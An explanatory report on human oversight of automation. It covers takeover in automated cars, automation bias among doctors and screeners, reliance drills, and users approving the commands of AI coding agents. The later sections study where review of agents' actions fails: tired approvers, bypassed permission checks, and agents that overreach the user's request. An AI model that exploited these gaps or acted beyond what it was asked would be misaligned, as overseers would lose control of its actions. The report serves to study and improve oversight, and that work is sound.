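| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time available instead of short | +1.35 seconds |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 seconds |
| Eyes closed beforehand instead of alert | +1.19 seconds |
| Looking at a task that isn't handheld | +0.29 seconds |
| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 seconds |
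| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 second |
| Request with sound instead of a visual one only | −1.41 seconds |

The figures for closed eyes and for sound rest on five or fewer studies each.

A longer takeover isn't necessarily worse, because drivers with time to spare use it to check their mirrors and adjust their position, while drivers in a hurry sometimes brake or swerve dangerously hard. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise engineers to give drivers more time, for instance with longer-range sensors, instead of trying to minimize the average takeover time.

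The average takeover time is also a poor guide to the slowest drivers, who are the most likely to crash. Suppose the drivers of two car models both take 2.7 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.3 seconds for one model and 2 seconds for the other. If the times follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, about 1% of drivers of the first model need more than seven seconds, compared with about 4% of drivers of the second. In the experiments, conditions with higher averages did tend to have a wider spread, so the average gives some indication of the slowest times. But the published averages leave out the worst failures, because drivers who never take over have no takeover time to record.

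The averages are probably also too low because many participants had practice. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people took part in several conditions, and people were about a second faster the second time. On a real road, a driver may go months before the first takeover request.

### An object the car didn't avoid

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, studied what drivers do when an automated car doesn't ask them to take over. They worked for Volvo Cars and recruited 106 of the company's employees, none of whom developed automated driving. Each participant sat at the wheel of a Volvo that drove itself around a test track, following another car at up to 70 km/h. For half an hour, the Volvo kept its speed and distance almost perfectly.

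The car in front then swerved out of the lane, revealing a stationary object about three seconds ahead, which was an inflatable car for some drivers and a full garbage bag for others. Drivers could also have glimpsed the object from a bend about ten seconds earlier.

In the first experiment, the researchers told 30 drivers to supervise the car but gave them no reminders. Eleven looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the object appeared. The car braked by itself this time, and only one driver steered before it braked.

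The other 76 drivers had much better preparation, but their car neither braked nor gave a warning. Sixteen read a two-page manual stressing that they were responsible for safety. The other 60 received half an hour of training, usually in a classroom up to two weeks before the drive. The trainers explained that the car did not detect objects on the road and that the driver would have to brake or steer around them. During the drive, all 76 got a message if they looked away too much, and 30 also got one if they took their hands off the wheel for more than five seconds.

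| Preparation | Reminders | Drivers who hit the object |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Eyes on the road | 5 of 16 |
| Training | Eyes on the road | 7 of 30 |
| Training | Eyes on the road and hands on the wheel | 9 of 30 |
| Total | | 21 of 76 (28%) |

The reminders got drivers to watch the road far more and to keep their hands on the wheel when told to. Yet 28% of the 76 drivers still hit the object. Most of the 76 were free to take their hands off the wheel, but of the nine who crashed despite the hands-on rule, seven had their hands on the wheel 15 seconds before the collision.

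With 76 drivers, the true crash rate under these conditions could be from about 19% to 39%. The comparison between the two trained groups is even weaker evidence, with no sign that the hands-on rule helped, but the rule could still have reduced the crash rate by about 15 percentage points.

### Did they expect the car to act?

Victor and colleagues argue that the drivers who crashed were looking at the object but expected the car to deal with it. Afterwards, drivers rated how far they had trusted the car to handle the situation, from 1 to 7. Those who crashed gave an average of 6.2 and the others 3.8. One driver recalled thinking "no it might handle this". Pipkorn and colleagues reanalysed the recordings and report that 95% of those who crashed said they had expected the car to act, although the researchers had told them it wouldn't.

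The timing of the drivers' movements only partly fits this account. Drivers showed surprise earlier when the object was a car than when it was a bag, but they put their hands on the wheel and steered at about the same time in both cases. However, the drivers who crashed were generally later than the others at every stage, starting with the first sign of surprise. In the four-step chain from signal to result, they may therefore have lost time noticing the object or recognising the danger, as well as deciding to act.

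The trust ratings are less convincing than they look because drivers gave them after the event. Drivers who hit the garbage bag may have explained it by saying they trusted the car, while those who had to steer around it had a new reason to trust it less. The two groups' ratings could therefore differ even if trust had not affected how they responded.

Attention also mattered more than the phrase "eyes on threat" in the paper's subtitle suggests. Among the 60 trained drivers, six of the 16 who crashed looked away at least once in the last five seconds, compared with about three of the 44 who didn't crash. Ten of all 21 drivers who crashed said they hadn't noticed the object before the car in front swerved, though cameras had recorded them looking towards it, so some may have looked without seeing it. Mistaken expectation is a much better explanation for the five untrained drivers who crashed,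 all of whom watched the road throughout the last five seconds.

The setting was artificial too. There was no other traffic, two of the researchers' staff rode in the car, and some drivers reasoned that hitting the object in a controlled test would do no harm. Two of the five untrained drivers who crashed said they had decided not to intervene. Drivers on a real road risk more in a crash, but they have also seen the car drive faultlessly for more than half an hour, and few have taken a class on its limitations.

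None of the 76 participants drove the course manually, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have hit the object without automation. The simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* compared manual driving with supervising an automated car. Drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later when supervising the car than when driving it, and came closer to a collision. When driving manually, most responded to hazards before they had to.

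### The Uber test driver in Tempe

A company that pays and trains people to watch the road might expect better results. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself at about 40 mph hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator was at the wheel. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the sequence of events:

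| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down |
| 5.6 | The car's radar detects Herzberg, and the software classes her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software keeps changing its classification and doesn't predict that she will cross the car's path |
| 1.2 | The software recognises an emergency but holds back the brakes for one second, without an alert |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
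| 0.2 | An alert sounds as the software plans to slow the car gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the wheel |

The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. In the last three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times. The NTSB concluded that she would probably have had time to avoid the crash, or make it less severe, if she had been watching the road.

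She had completed a three-week course and later refresher classes, and had driven the same route in automated mode 73 times. Uber had never reprimanded her and had given her an award for her performance a few months earlier. About 19 minutes before the crash, an alarm signaled that the system was switching off, and she took control three seconds later. One response proves little, but it shows that she could respond promptly to a takeover request and still miss a hazard that came without one on the same trip.

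Uber relied on the operator as its main safeguard in an emergency but did little to check that she was paying attention. It had a camera pointing at her but rarely reviewed the footage. Fortune (2019) reports that, less than five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of operators per car to one, while General Motors' affiliate Cruise used two. A second operator could have told her to put the phone away.

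Uber's engineers had also set the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later ran 20 simulations of the crash with its braking switched on, varying how Herzberg walked. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph before impact in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, so the real system might have done worse.

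Uber's own software braked hard only if braking could prevent a collision altogether. The one-second delay was meant to stop false alarms from causing violent braking, and it also gave the operator time to take over. But since the software gave no alert during that second, she had to recognise the emergency herself. Even an alert 1.2 seconds before impact would probably have come too late, because drivers in the urgent conditions that Zhang and colleagues reviewed took 2.25 seconds on average to take over.

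The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's poor supervision as a contributing factor. It described her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, a decline in monitoring closely related to the automation bias seen in other professions. Uber then put a second operator back in the car, began monitoring operators' attention in real time and made Volvo's braking available again. These changes seem more useful than longer training would have been, since the operator apparently knew what to do.

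### Does practice help?

Practice clearly speeds up responses to a takeover request, since drivers were one second faster at their second attempt. *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover*, a small 2025 experiment, also suggests that practice helps. Its 15 participants had fewer collisions in the last two scenarios, which combined elements they had already encountered, including true and false alarms. Neither result shows how long the benefit lasts.

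Drivers seem to respond less reliably to hazards without an alarm. Halfway through their drive, the 16 Volvo drivers who had read the manual faced a different failure, in which the car drifted into the next lane. Six of them let it drift. Fifteen minutes later, five of the 16 hit the bag, so seeing the car make one serious mistake evidently didn't prepare all of them for another.

The 60 trained drivers had been told that they would need to steer around objects, but they hadn't practised doing it in the test car, so their results are evidence against relying on instruction, not against drills. In a fairer test of drills, drivers would practise with several kinds of failure, including objects that the car ignores, and then face a new one without warning weeks later. Pilots who had practised varied failures did much better in a similar test, although they took it straight after practising.

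### Remote staff for driverless taxis

Driverless taxis have nobody at the wheel to take over, but a remote worker can look at a confusing situation and advise the car what to do. Senator Markey's office (2026) describes this work as giving approvals or clarifications, while the automated system remains responsible for driving. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that at Waymo, the largest US operator, only a special US-based team can move a vehicle remotely, and only when it has stopped.

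Remote staff are badly placed to prevent an imminent collision. Waymo (2026) gives a median delay of about 150 milliseconds each way between the car and its US centres, and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. A car travelling at 45 mph covers six to ten metres while a signal goes out and back, and the worker also needs time to understand the scene. The car therefore has to be able to stop safely without help, and the worker's advice matters mostly after it has stopped.

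Staffing could cause longer delays than the network does. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo has about 70 remote workers on duty at any time for some 3,000 taxis, or one for every 43. If each taxi needed one minute of help per hour, the workers would be busy about 70% of the time. If each needed two minutes, they couldn't keep up. Even if the usual workload is light, an event that makes many cars need help at once, such as a power cut that knocks out a city's traffic lights, could create a long queue of requests.

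A remote worker can also give the wrong answer. All seven companies that Senator Markey questioned said their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but his office notes that an NTSB investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car casts doubt on this. Koopman (2026) argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that the important question is whether the taxi and its remote assistant are acceptably safe together. To answer it, regulators would need to know how many requests the cars make, how long each request waits, and how often the advice is wrong. None of the seven companies disclosed how often its remote staff step in.

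## Professionals trained to catch errors made by AI and other automation

A doctor checking a chatbot's diagnosis has more time than the driver of an automated car, but gets no alert like the car's takeover request when the diagnosis is wrong. The doctor has to look for an error without knowing whether there is one, and then trust their own judgment over the chatbot's.

Automation bias, or accepting a machine's output or silence too readily, leads to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine didn't report it, and commission errors, in which a person follows the machine's wrong advice despite contradictory information. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both in a simple simulated flying task. Students with an automated aid missed about 41% of the events the aid failed to report, while students without an aid missed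 about 3% of the same events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though they had gauges they knew were reliable.

Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they were told came from an AI. The most experienced group rated about 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced group, the figures were about 80% and 20%.

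### What EU law requires

Three articles of the EU's AI Act deal with preparing people to work with AI. Article 4 concerns general knowledge of AI, which the Act calls AI literacy. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, and Article 26 sets out whom the organisations using those systems must assign to oversee them.

In July 2026 the EU weakened Article 4 and postponed the other two. Article 4 had required companies to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. The amending law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires companies only to "take measures to support the development" of that knowledge, and explicitly exempts them from guaranteeing any particular level in any individual. Lawmakers reasoned that a strict duty didn't suit every company and especially burdened small ones.

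| Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Article 4 | 2 February 2025 (weaker version since July 2026) |
| Articles 14 and 26, for listed uses such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

High-risk systems already on the market by these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

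Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to consider people's tendency to over-rely on a system's output (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, 2024). Article 26 requires overseers to have the necessary competence, training, authority and support (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, *Challenges of Human Oversight*). It doesn't specify how many hours of training they need or what test they should pass. Official technical standards may eventually add detail, but only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026 (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025).

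The requirement for authority matters as much as the one for training. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers had the formal right to override it, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or forbade them from doing so. In those offices, an adviser trained to spot the algorithm's mistakes could have done little about them.

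The EDPS's 2025 guidance is more specific than the Act about what to teach. It says overseers should learn how the system works, how it commonly fails, how to take back control, and whether to worry more about false positives or false negatives. In banking, for example, flagging a legitimate payment as fraud annoys a customer, but in cancer screening a missed tumour may kill a patient. The EDPS also suggests that overseers record their own judgment before seeing the system's output, if there is time, and says that encountering failures firsthand during training can reduce automation bias.

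### Practising with a machine that fails

A 2008 laboratory experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey supports that last claim. Twenty-four people ran a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended what to do. Some of them experienced occasional failures of the aid during training. The researchers recorded which readings people looked up before accepting a diagnosis, which measures checking more directly than asking people how much they trust the aid.

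People who had seen the aid fail during training checked significantly more. They still didn't always check enough, and they could still follow a false diagnosis when the aid later gave one. Those who followed false diagnoses tended to have checked the least.

A companion experiment suggests that people who see an aid miss faults learn that it can miss them, but not that its diagnoses can be wrong. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained another 24 people on a similar aid. During training, some experienced faults that the aid failed to report, while others were only told that this might happen. The first group watched the plant more carefully and made fewer omission errors, but they checked the aid's diagnoses no more than the others did and made just as many commission errors.

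In 2000 Skitka, Mosier and colleagues reported that instruction alone also had a partial effect, with training about automation bias reducing commission errors but not omission errors. This is plausible, because wrong advice gives a person something definite to check and a missing alert doesn't. Two-person crews made both kinds of error as often as people working alone, so having a second person review important decisions, as the EDPS advises, may not reduce these errors. The EDPS describes a version in which two people judge the case without seeing each other's answer. This seems safer than asking a colleague to confirm a decision that the machine has already influenced.

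Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, found that an aid's failures affect people more strongly than good experiences with it do. This is encouraging for trainers, who can show people only a few failures. But all these experiments took place in a laboratory. After training, a nurse or an engineer may see correct advice every day for a year, and the effect of those few failures could easily wear off.

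Manzey and Raja Parasuraman were more pessimistic in a 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, than the 2008 experiment would suggest. They concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". This is compatible with the 2008 experiment if "prevented" means eliminated, since the training in that experiment only reduced the problem. They also found that people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention. An employer might therefore gain more by giving overseers less to do at once than by giving them more training.

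### Forty-four doctors and a faulty chatbot

Professionals now consult chatbots, which are harder to check than the aids in these experiments because they explain wrong answers fluently. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All of them had completed 20 hours of training on what chatbots can do, how to question them and how to evaluate their answers critically.

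Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations, and the other half could consult versions in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases. Consulting the recommendations was optional, and all the doctors could also use conventional reference sources. Three assessors scored the doctors' reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in.

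| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the faulty advice lowered the reasoning score by 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These averages understate the harm from each error because they include the three cases with sound advice. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the doctors with faulty advice got the first-choice diagnosis right in about 62% of the altered cases, versus about 90% for the other group. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of each group consulted the chatbot, so the effect on doctors who read a faulty recommendation was probably larger.

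The trial shows that 20 hours of training didn't make these doctors immune to faulty advice. It can't show whether the training helped, because it included no untrained doctors, who might have done much worse. The trial also had no group working without the chatbot, so the doctors who saw faulty advice may have done worse than they would have alone, or may only have missed the help that the others received.

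In the 2026 trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors who had already had AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained planted errors in three of the cases. One group also saw the chatbot's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a red, amber or green light with a reliability score based on ratings from three other AI models. This group reasoned significantly better than the group that saw only the advice.

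A red light is close to a fixed trigger for the doctor, since it means "check this one". But the system works only when the other models detect the error. They may be good at detecting mistakes that a researcher has inserted and much worse at detecting those that all current models tend to make. A doctor who gets used to the lights could then trust a green one too much.

Medical schools have begun to teach the subject earlier. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot for second-year students that combined a lecture on AI's abilities and limits with a chatbot exercise, and notes that little research has examined automation bias at this stage of training. A trial could settle whether training helps doctors catch errors by randomly assigning them to training or no training, then giving all of them the same faulty advice.

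### Why people miss rare errors

In both trials, half of the cases in the faulty condition contained a serious error. A good chatbot makes such errors much less often, and people find rare things harder to spot.

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed that people miss more targets when targets are rare. Volunteers searched for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when only one in 100 did, although the tools were no harder to see. People who kept finding nothing gave up each search sooner and became more inclined to say that no tool was present.

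Part of this is sensible. Suppose a screener sees a dark shape in a bag. Let b be the share of bags with a threat, and let R be how many times more often such a shape appears in bags with a threat than in bags without one. To keep the total cost of mistakes as low as possible, the screener should report the shape if

R > (1 − b)/b × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

If half of the bags contain a threat and both mistakes are equally bad, the screener should report anything with R above 1. If only one bag in 100 does, R has to exceed 99. At an airport, though, a miss is worse, because it could mean a bomb on a plane, while a false alarm means opening a bag. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls back to 1. But people seem to adjust much more readily to how often they find something than to how bad a miss would be.

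Professionals show the same effect. In 2013 Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe added a set of mammograms to radiologists' ordinary screening work, where fewer than one woman in 100 has cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the set. When radiologists read the same images in a session where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%. An employer who tests overseers on a batch full of errors can therefore expect them to miss a much larger share if errors are rare in their actual work.

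### False threats at airport checkpoints

Real threats are rare in airport baggage, so airports add fake ones. Threat Image Projection (TIP) software inserts a picture of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag at unpredictable times. If the screener reports it, the software immediately confirms that it was a test. The software also notifies screeners when they miss a fake threat.

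The EDPS recommends similar tests for people who oversee automated decisions and credits TIP with preventing complacency, but gives no figures for its effect. Measuring the effect directly would be difficult because real bombs are far too rare for an airport to compare how many its screeners catch with and without TIP. Undercover inspectors carrying dummy weapons could provide a fair comparison if some checkpoints had TIP and similar ones didn't. The percentage of fake images that screeners catch helps identify those who need more practice, but it can't show whether screeners would do worse without the fakes.

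In laboratory experiments in 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to stop people from missing rare targets, and most failed. One that worked was a short burst of practice in which targets were common and people learned after each image whether they had been right. They then did better for a while, even though targets were rare again and they got no feedback.

If software adds a fake threat to one bag in 50, threats are still rare, and Wolfe's volunteers missed many targets at that rate. The immediate feedback may therefore matter more than the small increase in threats. A manager could combine the two methods by giving screeners a few minutes of intensive practice at the start of each shift and occasional fake images during it. Overseers of AI could do the same with past errors.

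### Reliance drills

It is hard to tell from how often staff agree with an AI system whether they rely on it too much. The EDPS reports that auditors of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. That rate is reasonable if the system is right that often. To judge whether the officers relied on it too much, the auditors would need to know which recommendations were wrong and how the officers responded to them.

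Hunter and colleagues propose a "reliance drill", in which an organisation secretly plants a mistake in AI-generated advice. Users pass if they recognise and reject the mistake, and those who accept it may be relying on the AI too much. Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance as following advice on a problem that the user would have solved better without it, so the planted mistake has to be one that the user could have avoided alone. A junior doctor who accepts an error that only a specialist would notice has not shown over-reliance in this sense.

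Their main example is a doctor who uses AI to draft replies to patients' emails:

1. The organisers decide what kind of error to plant. For medical emails, it should be small but capable of harming a patient's health.
2. They assess the risks. The software can block any email that contains a planted error, and doctors can suspend the drills when they need to send something urgent.
3. In about one email in 1,000, the AI receives a hidden instruction to include an error. If the doctor tries to send the email, the software flags it.
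4. The organisers check that the drill did no harm, and discuss the result with the doctor.
5. They warn a doctor who missed the error. Repeated failures lead to a course, and if many doctors fail, the organisation changes how it uses the AI or stops using it.

A language model can easily be made to produce convincing errors. Hunter and colleagues told GPT-4o Mini to mislead the user, then asked it which heart condition causes a particular sound. It named the wrong condition and gave a short, plausible explanation, although it usually answered correctly without that instruction. But errors produced on request may differ from those a model makes by accident, so staff could become good at finding requested errors and still miss accidental ones.

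The drills carry several risks. A doctor might act on false advice before anyone can intervene. Hunter and colleagues therefore rule out live drills in settings such as nuclear command, where staff could do them only in a separate training environment. Employees may become anxious if they think their employer might trick them at any moment. Some may switch to an AI tool that the employer doesn't monitor, and others may start to reject good advice.

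Making one email in 1,000 a drill also gives too few drills to judge an individual. A doctor who sends 50 emails a day for 220 days would face about 11 drills a year. Even a doctor who passed all 11 could have a true failure rate of up to 24%. A hospital with 100 such doctors would run about 1,100 drills a year, enough to estimate the average failure rate and see whether it changes after training.

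Hunter and colleagues proposed the drill but did not test it. They outlined a trial in which at least 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 difficult questions in an hour. One group would work without AI, a second would use AI, and a third would use AI with one or two planted errors and be told immediately whether they had caught them. The Pakistani trial planted errors in a similar way, but it used fictitious cases and did not tell the doctors during the test which advice was wrong. It therefore measured reliance without trying to reduce it.

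The closest practice with a long record is the simulated phishing attack, in which a company sends its own staff fake scam emails. Hunter and colleagues suggest it as a business model for reliance drills. But Daniele Lain and colleagues, who followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months, reported in 2022 that the training shown to people who fell for a fake email didn't make them more resistant. It even seemed to make some of them more likely to fall for later ones, perhaps because they felt that the company was protecting them. A drill can therefore measure a weakness well even if the training that follows doesn't correct it.

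### Is automation bias a mistake or a reasonable response?

One view is that people accept a machine's advice because doing so usually makes sense, and that training can't change this. Suppose an AI is wrong in one case in 200, and a careful check takes five minutes and finds 60% of errors. Checking 200 cases takes 1,000 minutes and finds 0.6 errors on average, so finding one error takes about 28 hours. If the AI improves until it is wrong only once in 2,000 cases, finding one takes about 280 hours. A doctor with a full waiting room may reasonably spend that time on patients instead.

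On this view, a course that warns people about automation bias tells them little they don't know. They will check more only if errors become more frequent or have worse consequences for them, or if checking becomes quicker. A doctor may also weigh the decision to check differently from the hospital, because checking takes the doctor's time while most of the harm from a missed error falls on the patient.

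The evidence that training can help is consistent with the view that people allocate their effort reasonably. People who have met failures in training may check more because they have a more realistic idea of how often the machine fails. But this view can't explain everything. Skitka's students followed wrong instructions when a glance at a reliable gauge would have shown the error, and the volunteers in Wolfe's experiments kept missing rare targets despite several attempts to change their approach. Exposure to failures can reduce such habits, at least for a short time and for the type of failure that people practise.

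Unannounced tests could get people to check more often without relying on their memory of past training. If people skip checks because checking is rarely worth the effort, the chance of a test gives them a personal reason to check. If they skip checks out of habit, a test with immediate feedback shows them what they missed.

More suspicion can also make results worse. Suppose an AI gives wrong advice in 50 of 1,000 cases, and an overseer catches 30 of the errors. If the overseer also replaces 5% of the 950 correct recommendations with wrong decisions, that adds about 48 errors, and the results are worse overall unless the 30 caught errors were much more serious. Organisations that run drills should therefore also count how often staff reject good advice, which a drill can't measure if users can only pass by rejecting something.

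## Users approving the actions of AI coding agents

A programmer who uses an AI coding agent may get a signal before every command, unlike a doctor, who gets none when a chatbot's diagnosis is wrong. A coding agent is a language model that writes software and acts on the user's computer by editing files, running commands and connecting to other services. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a manual mode in which it stops before most such actions and shows a permission prompt. The user reads the proposed action and approves or refuses it.

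### The same prompt for every command

A permission prompt is a weak trigger because it looks the same for harmless and destructive commands except for the command's text, which may not reveal what the command does. For example, "python3 setup.py" runs whatever instructions are in the file setup.py, so a user who hasn't read the file can't judge the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which gives this example, analyzes 290 reports of agents misusing files. Weak review by users played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of those cases, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt gave too little information for them to decide (a few involved both).

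The effect of a command can also depend on where it runs. In *Shall We Approve?* (2026), an agent proposes the same command in two projects. The command, which deletes old build files and rebuilds the program, is safe in one project and harmful in the other, so nobody can tell from the command alone whether it is safe.

Users don't always read the clues they get. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on a browser game in which players approve or refuse an agent's commands against the clock. The threat they missed most often was the command "npm run analyze", which runs a script stored in the project. A log just above the prompt showed that this script would send data to an outside server, but 65% of players approved it.

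British train drivers came to cancel a cab warning by habit because the same horn sounded whether or not they had to brake. Permission prompts create the same conditions, and a programmer may answer dozens or hundreds of them a day.

### One dangerous command in mid-session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports a controlled experiment on how people respond to these prompts. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor, and they knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run anything dangerous. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its classifier, a second AI model that reviews an agent's actions in place of the user.

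The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89.0%). Anthropic adds that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. The rest follows by subtraction:

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
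| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If both the tester and the classifier had to approve a command before it ran, they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%. Adding the tester to the classifier therefore raises the share stopped by just over half a percentage point. If the average session had 20 prompts, the testers would have answered about 3,500 prompts for each extra command they caught.

Testers would have added more if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's. They blocked 14.6% of the commands that the classifier also blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed, six instead of the 16 one would expect from their overall rate. A gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 100 studies. The commands that got past the classifier were apparently harder for people too. In general, if c is the share of dangerous commands the classifier catches, and h is the share of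 its misses that the human catches, then

combined catch = c + (1 − c) × h

Here that is 0.890 + 0.110 × 0.052, or about 0.896. A reviewer who caught 60% of the classifier's misses would raise the total to about 96%, so a second check by a person could help a lot if the person were good at it.

Testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands later in a session, stopping about 17% of those that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start, which would make the effect of fatigue look larger than it is. Still, 5% is probably the better estimate of how often a programmer would block a dangerous command late in a working day.

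### Would trained users do better?

Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it had a commercial interest in showing that the product's automatic mode is safe, and it chose what to test and what to publish. The counts are simple, and the commercial interest isn't a reason to reject them. But Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for the testers or the classifier in this test, which matters because a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

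The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own code. They lost nothing if a command deleted practice files, so some may have approved commands they would have refused at work. But they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which tends to make people more careful.

The main limitation of this result as evidence about trained responses is that nobody had trained the testers to respond to dangerous commands. They hadn't learned which kinds of command are dangerous, hadn't practised refusing them and had no reason to expect one. Their behaviour is closer to that of a driver who has never heard of red signals than to that of a qualified driver. The 13.6% measures how often people catch a dangerous command while they are busy with something else.

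Two other results from 2026 show people doing much better when bad actions are common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a pass for an airport lounge. The 34 participants who decided on every action separately blocked 59.6% of the actions that overreached. They let through 94.1% of the actions the task required, a false alarm rate of about 6%.

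| | Anthropic's testers | Yan's participants | Players of the scalex.dev game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad actions | One per session | 7 of 18 | About 34% |
| Share of bad actions blocked | 13.6% | 59.6% | About two thirds |
| Share of good actions blocked | Not given | 5.9% | Up to 59% for a single command |

Yan's participants read plain descriptions instead of computer commands. One of the seven actions was an unrequested call to check a flight, which nearly everyone approved. They blocked 68% of the other six actions. The game's players knew that their only job was to spot threats. They caught 88% of obviously destructive commands but only 65% of those that read passwords or other files outside the task. Some of their success came from blocking too much, since 45% blocked a routine command to delete a folder of build output. Only about a fifth of players caught every threat while blocking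 at most one in five safe commands.

These people differed from Anthropic's testers in too many ways to tell how much each difference mattered. The rarity of bad actions is a likely cause, because people miss more of what they seldom find. The results show that untrained people can catch most bad actions under favourable conditions, which leaves room for training to help. In a fair test of training, programmers would learn a few types of dangerous command, see occasional fake ones during ordinary work with immediate feedback, and then be tested on new types weeks later. The researchers would also have to count the harmless commands that the programmers refused.

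### What users do at work

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave the figure as 93% in March 2026. Most commands are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. But testers who had already answered 50 prompts blocked only about 5% of dangerous commands, hardly more than the 3% of all commands that ordinary users refuse.

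Users' settings are clearer evidence that many have given up on the prompts. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without asking. Many of these rules cover any Python or JavaScript program, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. A response rate based only on the prompts people see omits these sessions, just as the rate for collision-avoidance commands omits aircraft with the system switched off.

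Independent surveys suggest the same. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) questioned 107 software practitioners about permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These are self-reports, so respondents were probably less careful than they said. One interviewee said that reviewing everything defeats the purpose of a fast tool if "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

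Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't seem to be much more careful than others when approving its actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers. Of these, 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Reviewing the finished code can't replace checking the actions, because an agent can delete data or read a password file without leaving a trace in the code.

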